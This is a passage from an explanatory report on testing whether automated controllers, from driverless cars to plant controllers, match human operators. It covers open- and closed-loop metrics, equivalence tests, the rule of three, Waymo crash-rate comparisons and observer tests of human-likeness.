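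The networks were tested in a town and weather they hadn't seen in training. Among the half of the results with the lowest steering error, the correlation between average squared steering error and completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. When the researchers used squared error to pick the best driver from a small group of networks, they picked correctly in 6 of 12 cases.

Two of the networks had similar steering errors on the recordings, and graphs of their steering showed no obvious difference in quality. Yet one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. In one turn, its steering was badly wrong for a short time, which caused a crash but hardly changed its average error. The researchers noted that random errors to the left and right may only make a car wobble, while a small error that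 persists in one direction will eventually take it off the road.

Adding images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77. These images are closer to the view from a car that has started to leave its course, so they test whether the network can steer back. Changing the error formula helped less. The best alternative formula, using only the forward camera, reached 0.65.

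The networks are old, and nearly all the evidence comes from one simulator. The researchers expected the weak relationship to carry over to real roads but weren't sure the detailed figures would.

### Predicting closed-loop driving from recordings

Driving researchers have since tried to make replay-type tests, which they call "open-loop", more informative without running a full simulation. The scoring method in *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the car following its planned path for a few seconds, while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. It checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, rather than measuring how far the path lies from the human driver's. This score tracked closed-loop results better than an older open-loop score did. The match improved when the researchers shortened the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4, as one would expect if errors build up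 over time.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a way to test recovery. Their method has two stages:

1. The planner (the part of the system that chooses the car's path) receives a real recorded scene and produces a four-second plan, which the researchers simulate and score.
2. The planner then receives artificial camera images from several places where a car might be four seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's position and at various distances along the road. It makes a new plan from each one. The scores count for more if the starting point is close to where the planner's own first plan ended.

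The researchers generate all the images beforehand. Each scene needs about 13 plans, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop simulation, and the plans can be computed in parallel.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving systems that other researchers had tested in both open loop and closed loop. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the car.

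| Score from recordings | Systems | Correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path (Cao and colleagues) | 83 | Almost none |
| Simulated plan, one stage (Cao and colleagues) | 83 | 0.83 |
| Simulated plan, two stages (Cao and colleagues) | 83 | 0.89 |
| Distance from the human path (Wang and colleagues) | 7 | Not significant |
| NAVSIM score (Wang and colleagues) | 8 | 0.90, by rank |

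Both studies found that similarity to the human driver was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. The scores that predicted it well were based on what a plan would lead to, so they measure outcomes more than resemblance to a person. Cao and colleagues don't penalize a plan for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene. They acknowledge that this could hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

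The high correlations should be interpreted with care. Cao and colleagues' 83 planners included ten very simple ones that just continued the car's current motion. A score can separate bad planners from good ones and still fail to show which of two good ones is better. A correlation of 0.89 also leaves about a fifth of the variation in closed-loop scores unexplained. Wang and colleagues' correlation is based on only eight systems.

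One of those eight, SafeDrive, came third on recordings but fifth in closed-loop driving. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it drove cautiously, and Bench2Drive penalises cars that go too slowly. Closed-loop scores depend on such scoring rules. Another system, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under one version of the rules and 73.86 under another.

Cao and colleagues also directly measured the effect of leaving the human driver's path. A planner trained on real images scored 62.3 on real scenes and 61.0 on artificial images of the same scenes, so the artificial images themselves lowered its score only slightly. Its score fell to 44.2 when it started from positions off the human driver's path, a drop that an ordinary replay test would not have shown.

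All these studies use a simulator as the standard for closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues state that they haven't shown a correlation with the performance of real vehicles. For someone about to hand over a real process, a good replay-type score is a reason to run a closed-loop trial but can't replace it, and a poor score may save the expense of running one.

### Trials in the process industries

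Developers of nuclear plant controllers often test them in closed loop on a simulator, but without recordings of operators to compare them with. Lee, Arigi and Kim (2019), in *A Power Increase Autonomous Algorithm based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to raise a simulated reactor from 2% to 100% power. They judged it by whether the power stayed between an upper and a lower limit during the increase.

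In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, Lee and Kim came closer to comparing their controller with human work. The controller took a simulated small reactor from zero to full power in 7 hours and 43 minutes without breaking an operating limit. They compared the reactor's power at each step with a timeline they had written themselves, and reported a correlation of 0.9978. At one step, however, the reactor was at 9.45% power instead of the 15% in the timeline.

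Both figures can be right because correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If a tank controller kept the valve exactly 10 points below the operator's setting all day, its correlation with the operator would be 1, but it would empty the tank. Lee and Kim also write that their controller makes smaller and less frequent adjustments near its target, as experienced operators do. This may be true, but a timeline written by researchers can't confirm it.

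Engineers tested the controller for the distillation column at Yokkaichi in versions of all three arrangements, according to Yokogawa's (2022) announcement with JSR, the plant's owner. They first trained it on a simulator built from the plant's design information, then checked it against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. Next they gave it live data and checked whether it was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. After these tests, the controller ran the column for 35 days, with the plant's existing safety interlocks in place and a plan for dealing with a malfunction.

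This is a sensible order, but the early checks can't have established everything they appear to cover. Past data don't react to a controller, so "stable" at that stage can only mean that its outputs were steady, not that the column would have been. The product quality during the live check is also hard to interpret, because the companies don't say whether the operators set the valves by their own judgement or followed the controller's instructions. In the first case, the quality was the result of the operators' decisions, while in the second, the check was closer to a closed-loop trial with a person in between.

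The 35 days of control were much stronger evidence. Yokogawa reports that the column made only saleable product and that people basically only had to monitor it, although rain, snow and sudden changes in air temperature could disturb the process. The trial ran from 17 January to 21 February, so it included no summer weather, which is one reason the longer field test that followed was useful.

The companies reported all of this themselves. The comparison with the operators consisted of the veterans' opinions and general statements about quality, yield and energy. The announcement contains no figures for how often the controller and the operators chose similar valve positions.

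## Statistical tests of equivalence and the amount of observation they need

A trial that measures both the controller and the operators will almost never produce equal figures. In a hypothetical trial, engineers trigger the tank's low-level alarm in a simulator, ten times with operators and ten times with the controller, and time each response. The controller confirms the reading before it responds, so its times vary too. The operators average 12.0 seconds and the controller averages 12.4, both with a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of 3 seconds. The plant manager asks whether the controller responds as fast as the operators.

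### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

The usual test assumes that the true averages are equal and checks whether the data make this hard to believe. It divides the observed difference by its standard error, the amount by which it typically varies by chance. For two groups of *n* trials with the same standard deviation *s*,

standard error = *s* × √(2/*n*)

With ten trials each, the standard error is 1.34 seconds. The observed difference of 0.4 seconds is 0.3 standard errors, and it would have to exceed about 2.1 standard errors to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

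The engineers can truthfully report no significant difference. But if the controller were 2 seconds slower, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Running fewer trials would make a finding of "no difference" more likely, so engineers who want that result have a reason to collect less evidence.

Treating a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. Of these, 67% claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary set in advance.

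### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test assumes the opposite, that the controller differs from the operators by a meaningful amount, and checks whether the data rule this out. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to such tests in medicine, notes that only an infinite sample could show exact equivalence. The engineers therefore have to agree in advance on an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as unimportant, which here is 2 seconds.

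The method that Tomek and colleagues describe consists of two one-sided tests. One assumes that the controller is at least 2 seconds slower than the operators, and the other that it is at least 2 seconds faster. If *d* is the observed difference, Δ the margin and SE the standard error, the two test values are

*t*(slower) = (Δ − *d*) / SE

*t*(faster) = (Δ + *d*) / SE

Both must exceed about 1.7 to show equivalence at the 5% level.

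| Trials each | Standard error | *t*(slower) | *t*(faster) | 90% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 s | 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.9 to 2.7 s |
| 50 | 0.60 s | 2.7 | 4.0 | −0.6 to 1.4 s |

With ten trials each, the engineers have just enough evidence that the controller isn't 2 or more seconds faster, but too little evidence that it isn't 2 or more seconds slower. They have shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 50 trials each and the same averages, they have shown equivalence. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusions, because the two groups count as equivalent when the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 seconds.

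With 500 trials each, the 0.4-second difference would become statistically significant, at 2.1 standard errors. The controller would be slower than the operators but still equivalent to them within the agreed margin, because the plant had already decided that a difference this small didn't matter.

These calculations assume that every trial is independent. If the 50 operator responses came from five people with ten trials each, they would contain less information, because one person's responses resemble each other. If differences between people made up 30% of the total variance, the 50 responses would contain only about as much information as 14 independent ones. Testing more operators, even with fewer trials each, therefore gives a better comparison between a controller and operators in general.

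### Equivalence and non-inferiority

If a faster response than the operators' is acceptable, a plant can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the controller is worse by less than the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes this as a one-sided equivalence test, which needs fewer participants for the same chance of success.

If the controller averaged 5 seconds, it would fail the equivalence test because it was 7 seconds faster, but it would easily pass the non-inferiority test. Non-inferiority therefore suits a claim that the controller's outcomes are at least as good as the operator's, while equivalence suits a claim that it behaves the same way. Matching the operators' timing sometimes matters in practice. If a pump downstream needs ten seconds to get ready after an alarm, a controller that opens the valve after one second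 could cause a problem that the operators never caused.

Repeated non-inferiority tests can also miss a slow decline. A plant might replace its controller four times, each time with one 1.5 seconds slower than the last. Every replacement could pass against its predecessor, but the final controller would be 6 seconds slower than the one the plant started with. Comparing each new version with the original human reference prevents this.

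### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues write that there is no universal rule for choosing a margin, and that the choice depends on the consequences of acting on the result. Some fields have a convention. For a generic drug, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average measurement to that of the original drug has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. In other cases, researchers can base the margin on a known effect. In Tomek and colleagues' example of a muscle experiment, a change of about 0.3 pH units could explain a loss of force, so the researchers might treat changes below 0.1 units as negligible.

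The tank engineers can choose a margin by working back from an accident. Suppose a pipe bursts, the level falls by 1 cm a second, and the pump downstream starts to draw in air when the level is 20 cm below the alarm. That leaves 20 seconds to respond after the alarm. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, increasing the average from the operators' 12 seconds to 14 raises the share of responses longer than 20 seconds from about 0.4% to 2.3%. A margin of 2 seconds may therefore be too generous for this alarm, even though the average is still well under 20 seconds.

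A stricter margin needs more trials. With a margin of 1 second, 50 trials each would not show equivalence, because *t*(slower) would fall to 1.0. If the averages stayed the same, the engineers would need about 137 trials each, compared with 20 for a margin of 2 seconds. With a margin of 3 seconds, 10 trials each would have shown equivalence. This gives the engineers a reason to prefer a wide margin, and if they choose the margin after seeing the results, they can usually find one that the controller passes.

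### Similar averages with different tails

The test with 50 trials compared only averages. Another controller might respond to 49 alarms out of 50 in about 12 seconds and to the other one in 32 seconds. Its average would be 12.4 seconds and its standard deviation about 3 seconds, so it would pass that test. In the burst-pipe accident, however, it would respond too late once in 50 alarms, compared with about once in 260 for the operators.

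Engineers can look for rare slow responses by comparing the slowest responses, or the share that take longer than 20 seconds, as well as the averages. But a few dozen trials contain little information about events this rare. There is a 36% chance that 50 trials would include none of the controller's 32-second responses.

### The rule of three

If a failure never occurs during a test, the engineers can still calculate how common it might be. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

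(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After fifty alarms without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. The professional operators whom Park and colleagues recorded averaged six errors per 1,000 tasks. To show that a controller errs no more often than they did, engineers would need about 500 tasks without an error. If the controller made one error, the upper bound on its error rate over *n* tasks would rise from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and engineers would need about 790 tasks in all.

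*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the calculation, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million.

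A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes while the miles are being counted. The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini states this condition in a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strictly, a software update restarts the count, unless the developer can give a reason to think that the old miles still apply.

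### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities aim to limit failures that could destroy an airliner to about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines running together about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, also need too much testing. Butler and Finelli then considered fault-tolerant software, in which separately written programs do the same job so that the system can keep working if one fails.

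Testing two programs separately can show how reliable they are together only if their failures are independent. If they are, and each program fails in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A hundred machines could test each program for the required 300,000 hours in about four months. But two programmers may misunderstand the same difficult case and make the same mistake. Showing that the programs fail independently would require measuring how often both fail together, but joint failures are too rare for the engineers to measure.

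Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using a different calculation. If an engineer initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance of another *u* hours without a failure after *t* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *u*). A year without a failure therefore gives only an even chance of a second such year. Other kinds of evidence, such as knowledge of how the controller works, can justify more confidence. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

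These arguments apply to extreme requirements. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The tank is probably one of the easier cases. If the plant can accept one missed alarm in 100, it needs about 300 simulated alarms, which engineers could run in a few days. Real alarms occur once a month, so collecting 300 of them would take 25 years.

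### Driverless cars and human crash rates

Driverless fleets have since covered distances that were not feasible in 2016. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison excludes motorways and gives more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most.

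| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash numbers that Waymo's percentages imply, treating the human rate as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. The intervals cover only chance variation, not mistakes in choosing or measuring the benchmark.

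The peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, the same 56.7 million that the British government cited. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than human drivers', with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any crash type.

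As with the alarm times, "not significantly worse" can mean that there is too little data. In the newer figures, Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the benchmark predicts 13. Nine crashes are compatible with a crash rate from about 68% lower than that of human drivers to 31% higher.

Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if no one dies in those miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small to find a significant difference. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over this distance. They would have about a 5% chance of none, so even a record with no deaths would be borderline evidence of an improvement. Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its hardware and software, so the total describes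 the fleet's history better than the current version.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a more independent comparison, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Companies have to report far more minor incidents than drivers report to the police, so the researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's name on the side. They judged that 22% of the incidents in their sample, which covered several companies, were or might have been reportable.

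The IIHS summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 64 of these crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Chance variation in 64 crashes gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction, but different judgements about what a reasonable person would report could move the result further. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

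The human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same period, over 4,000 times as many, but this imbalance barely affects the precision of the comparison because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval hardly changes once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles.

### Objections to the benchmark

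Critics have questioned which human drivers the comparison uses. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its headline that the standard is too low. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average includes distracted, tired and impaired drivers. A car could therefore beat the average and still drive worse than the careful and competent driver of British law.

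Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety, so the right comparison is everyone who currently drives. It also says that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims offer a partial check. In a study covering 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Drivers of the newest cars can also be tired or drunk, so the second comparison doesn't isolate sober, attentive drivers.

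Other objections concern the driving conditions. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by location should account for some of this difference in the company's own figures, but it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Professional drivers might be a closer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber and other ride-hail driving in San Francisco as a benchmark, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator.

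The data are also uneven. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 75%, which is still large.

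A driverless car also has one fewer person in it who could be hurt, and sometimes it is empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies and found that 52% of the vehicles were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of this gap. Waymo's best answer to this problem is its airbag data, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deployed fell by a similar amount.

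### Fewer crashes of a different kind

Together, these comparisons give strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the same kinds of city street. They don't show that the cars drive like people, and the mix of crash types suggests otherwise. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those the human benchmark predicts.

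Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include other companies. A language model sorted the companies' written accounts into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For turns across another vehicle's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The model agreed with the coded crash type only 74% of the time, but Jang found that its errors made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it was. The result for turns is less certain, because the coded data can't confirm it independently.

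In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with once for human drivers. In junction crashes and sideswipes, driverless vehicles were far more often stationary at impact than human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% compared with 65%).

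Crash reports can't fully explain these differences. A car that seldom hits the one in front may leave a longer gap, brake earlier or drive more slowly. If other drivers hit a car while it is stationary, it may have stopped sensibly or somewhere no person would have stopped. Researchers would need records of ordinary driving, including the many uneventful miles, to distinguish between these explanations.

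## Whether people watching can tell machine from human

An observer test is one way to find out how a driverless car looks to people on an ordinary journey, which crash records show little about. Judges watch human and machine runs in random order and say which is which. They don't grade competence, as an examiner would.

For the tank, an engineer could take 100 one-hour recordings of the display from the operator's shifts and 100 from the controller's, shuffle them, and ask operators from another plant to judge which are which. The recordings should differ only in whether the operator or the controller set the valve. If the controller's recordings show the valve position to one decimal place and the operator's show whole numbers, the judges can get every answer right without looking at the level.

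### Checking simulation models

Asking people to tell a machine from a human comes from Turing's imitation game. Engineers have adapted the idea to check whether a computer simulation resembles the system it represents. Lee Schruben described this use in *Establishing the Credibility of Simulations* (1980). People who know the real system, such as a factory's managers, receive a mixture of real and simulated reports in the same format and try to pick out the simulated ones. If they succeed, the modellers ask how they could tell and use the answers to improve the simulation.

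In a tutorial on validating simulation models, Sargent notes that modellers can apply most validation techniques either subjectively or with a statistical test. An observer test needs both, because the judges give subjective opinions, and a statistical test on the number of correct answers shows whether they were right more often than guessing would explain.

### Measuring how well judges discriminate

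Suppose the judges call 60 of the 100 controller recordings "machine", a hit rate of 60%. They also call 45 of the operator's recordings "machine", a false alarm rate of 45%. The hit rate means little by itself, because a judge who answered "machine" every time would score 100%. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), uses both rates:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Here z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is about 0.38.

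The formula assumes that each recording gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions form two equally wide bell curves, one for the controller and one for the operator. The judge says "machine" whenever the impression passes some threshold, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A more suspicious judge with a lower threshold might score 90% hits and 82% false alarms. That judge has about the same d′ as the first judges, but is right only 54% of the time, compared with 57.5% for them.

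A d′ of zero means the judges can't tell human runs from machine runs. With equal numbers of each, a judge who favors neither answer is right about 69% of the time when d′ is 1 and 84% when it is 2.

An estimate of d′ also has a margin of error. With 100 recordings of each kind, the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from about 0.03 to 0.73, which barely excludes 0, the value expected from guessing. With 20 of each, it would run from about −0.4 to 1.2. That result, like the ten alarm trials, would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

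### Lane changes filmed from behind

The largest driving study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Turing in the Driver's Seat*, filmed a Tesla Model S from a following car on fast multi-lane roads between Coventry and Birmingham. They chose 60 five-second clips of lane changes, half by Autopilot and half by a human driver. In an online survey, 769 people watched the clips and classified the lane changes as human or Autopilot.

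Across 34,325 judgements, people said "Autopilot" for 50.2% of Autopilot's lane changes and 49.5% of the human driver's, a d′ of about 0.02. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the share of correct answers would be 49.8% to 50.9%. A small number of judgements therefore can't explain this result, but the judgements cover only 60 clips of one car model, which is a much smaller sample of driving.

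The clips also gave the judges little evidence. A person started each automated lane change by moving the indicator stalk, so Autopilot did not decide when to move over. Every lane change in the clips was successful. Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate that changing lane takes 1.5 seconds, or 6.6 seconds including the glances and judgements beforehand, so a five-second clip can't show all of the preparation. They describe their conditions as very specific and call for tests from other viewpoints.

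### Passengers on real roads and in a simulator

Passengers feel the braking and steering as well as see the road. In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, Li and colleagues (2022) had 69 people ride in the back seat of a car on real roads and rate how human the driver seemed after each of three stages of the route. The researchers compared the average ratings with the midpoint of the scale and concluded that passengers detected the AI driver at a level above chance.

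*Bot or Not*, a poster by Liu, Wu and colleagues on the same study, gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI driver scored 0.33 and the human driver 0.46. The human driver was also slightly below the midpoint, so passengers seem to have leaned towards suspecting a machine whoever was driving. The gap of 0.13 between the two drivers is therefore a better measure of detection than the AI driver's shortfall of 0.17 from the midpoint. The gap varied along the route, from 0.05 in the second stage to 0.25 in the third.

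*Driving from Vision through Differentiable Optimal Control* (Acerbo, Swevers and colleagues, 2024) describes DriViDOC, a controller designed to learn from human demonstrations. It combines learning from camera images with model predictive control, a standard engineering method that repeatedly predicts the vehicle's motion over a short period and chooses the best control action. A 2026 study compared DriViDOC with a conventional model predictive controller and a human driver, using a simulator that moves its occupants to imitate the forces in a real car.

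*Is this the real driver, or is it just a robot?* (Acerbo, 2026), the lead researcher's summary of the study, reports that the 40 participants could barely tell DriViDOC from a human but spotted the conventional controller almost every time. Both controllers kept to their lane correctly, but participants recognized the conventional one by its position within the lane and small variations in speed. The summary gives no detection rates, so it is hard to say how close "barely" is to chance, and the developers of DriViDOC ran the study themselves.

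### An accuracy of 0.673

*Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 judges drove in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. They shared a virtual motorway with another car, which was controlled either by a person in a linked simulator in a separate room or by i4Driving, a computer model meant to provide realistic traffic for virtual tests of automated vehicles.

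In the three scenarios, the other car joined the motorway from a slip road, overtook a lorry, or had to swap lanes with the participant. Each participant met both the human driver and the model in every scenario, and had three attempts with each before giving a rating. Participants rated the model as significantly less realistic than the human driver (p < 0.001). Yet Tang and colleagues write that participants "could not reliably distinguish" the two, because their accuracy was only 0.673.

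The researchers told participants that a computer controlled every car and asked them to rate its realism from 1 to 7. Participants never said who was driving. Afterwards, the researchers counted ratings of 1 to 3 as "model" and 5 to 7 as "human", and dropped the 4s. This left 156 of the 180 ratings, of which 105 (a proportion of 0.673) matched the actual driver.

Tang and colleagues did not report testing whether this accuracy was above chance. Guessing by coin toss would give an average of 78 correct answers out of 156, with a standard deviation of √(156 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 6.2. The participants gave 105 correct answers, which is 4.3 standard deviations above that average. Coin tossing would produce a result at least this far from 78, in either direction, about once in 50,000 experiments.

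That figure assumes the judgements were independent, but each participant made up to six. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variance, the 156 judgements would be about as informative as 69 independent ones, and the result would still be 2.9 standard errors above chance. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) reports a test in which 28 of 41 people (68.3%) judged one version of an animated figure more human-like than another. That is nearly the same percentage, and it was significant in an exact test (p = 0.028) with about a quarter as many judgements.

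The participants in Munich were often wrong, but they did much better than chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model's driving was indistinguishable from a person's. "Could not reliably distinguish" is fair if it means that nobody should depend on a single verdict.

The table of results also assigns 108 judgements to the human driver, which is impossible because 30 participants rated the human driver three times each, giving at most 90. Swapping the rows and columns gives 77 judgements of the model and 79 of the human driver, which is possible. On this reading, participants took the model for a machine in 37 of 77 judgements and the human driver for one in 11 of 79, so d′ is about 1.0, nearly the same as the printed layout gives.

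The labels matter more for the paper's explanation. Tang and colleagues write that participants judged the human driver unrealistic 40 times. If the labels are swapped, those are the 40 times the model passed as human.

### Comparing with the human driver's own score

Observers also mistake people for machines, so a controller can match a human driver without convincing everyone. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) showed participants videos of a car cutting in. When a person was driving, participants identified the driver as human in 69% of cases. The paper argues that this percentage is a more reliable standard for a driver model than a fixed pass mark.

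The table puts several results on the same scale. For the cutting-in videos, it counts everyone who did not answer "human" as answering "machine". For Tang and colleagues' results, it uses the corrected labels.

| What people judged | Machine called "machine" | Human called "machine" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot lane changes (Stanton and colleagues) | 50.2% | 49.5% | 0.02 |
| Cutting in, pre-optimised model | 26% | 31% | −0.15 |
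| Cutting in, game-theory model | 37% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Cutting in, rule-based model | 65% | 31% | 0.88 |
| Motorway interaction (Tang and colleagues) | 48% | 14% | 1.04 |

The pre-optimised model's negative value means people called it human slightly more often than they did the real driver. Participants could not significantly distinguish either this model or the game-theory model from the human driver. Judging by the percentages, only the rule-based model was clearly distinguishable.

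### Why the results differ

These studies differ in several ways at once, including the controller, so the table can't show how much each difference matters. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?* (Cascetta, Cartenì and Di Francesco, 2022) tested cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. People's answers were no better than chance in some conditions, but they were right 62% to 69% of the time during moderate braking, in heavy congestion and when the car kept its lane at over 100 km/h. A result from easy driving may therefore not apply to the same car in a traffic jam.

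Viewpoint affects which differences a judge can perceive. The lane-keeping habits that identified the conventional controller in Acerbo's study might be hard to see from behind the car, and nobody watching a video can feel the brakes jerk. How long the judge watches matters too, because some habits only show up through repetition. A driver who brakes at exactly the same distance from every junction is probably a machine, but a five-second clip is too short to show that pattern.

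The driving studies offer less evidence about expertise. In Stanton and colleagues' survey, 331 people had some experience of driver assistance systems, but the results cover only the whole group. Schruben had good reason to choose people who knew the system. An experienced tank operator would notice a valve moving by a third of a point, while a visitor might not know that operators prefer round numbers. But a judge can know how people normally do a job without knowing what mistakes a particular machine is likely to make.

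Judges who can provoke the controller can discover behaviour that they would miss by only watching. In the slip-road scenario, some of Tang and colleagues' participants accelerated to stop the other car from merging. The model had no way to handle a failed merge, so the car continued along the hard shoulder or vanished at the end of the slip road. Fifteen participants made 21 comments about this. If they had let the car in, they would have seen an ordinary merge, which several participants described as natural.

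*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar test at a junction, where the judge drives straight while a person or a language model turns left across the judge's path. The judge also rates their confidence from 1 to 5, which helps separate guesses from firm recognition.

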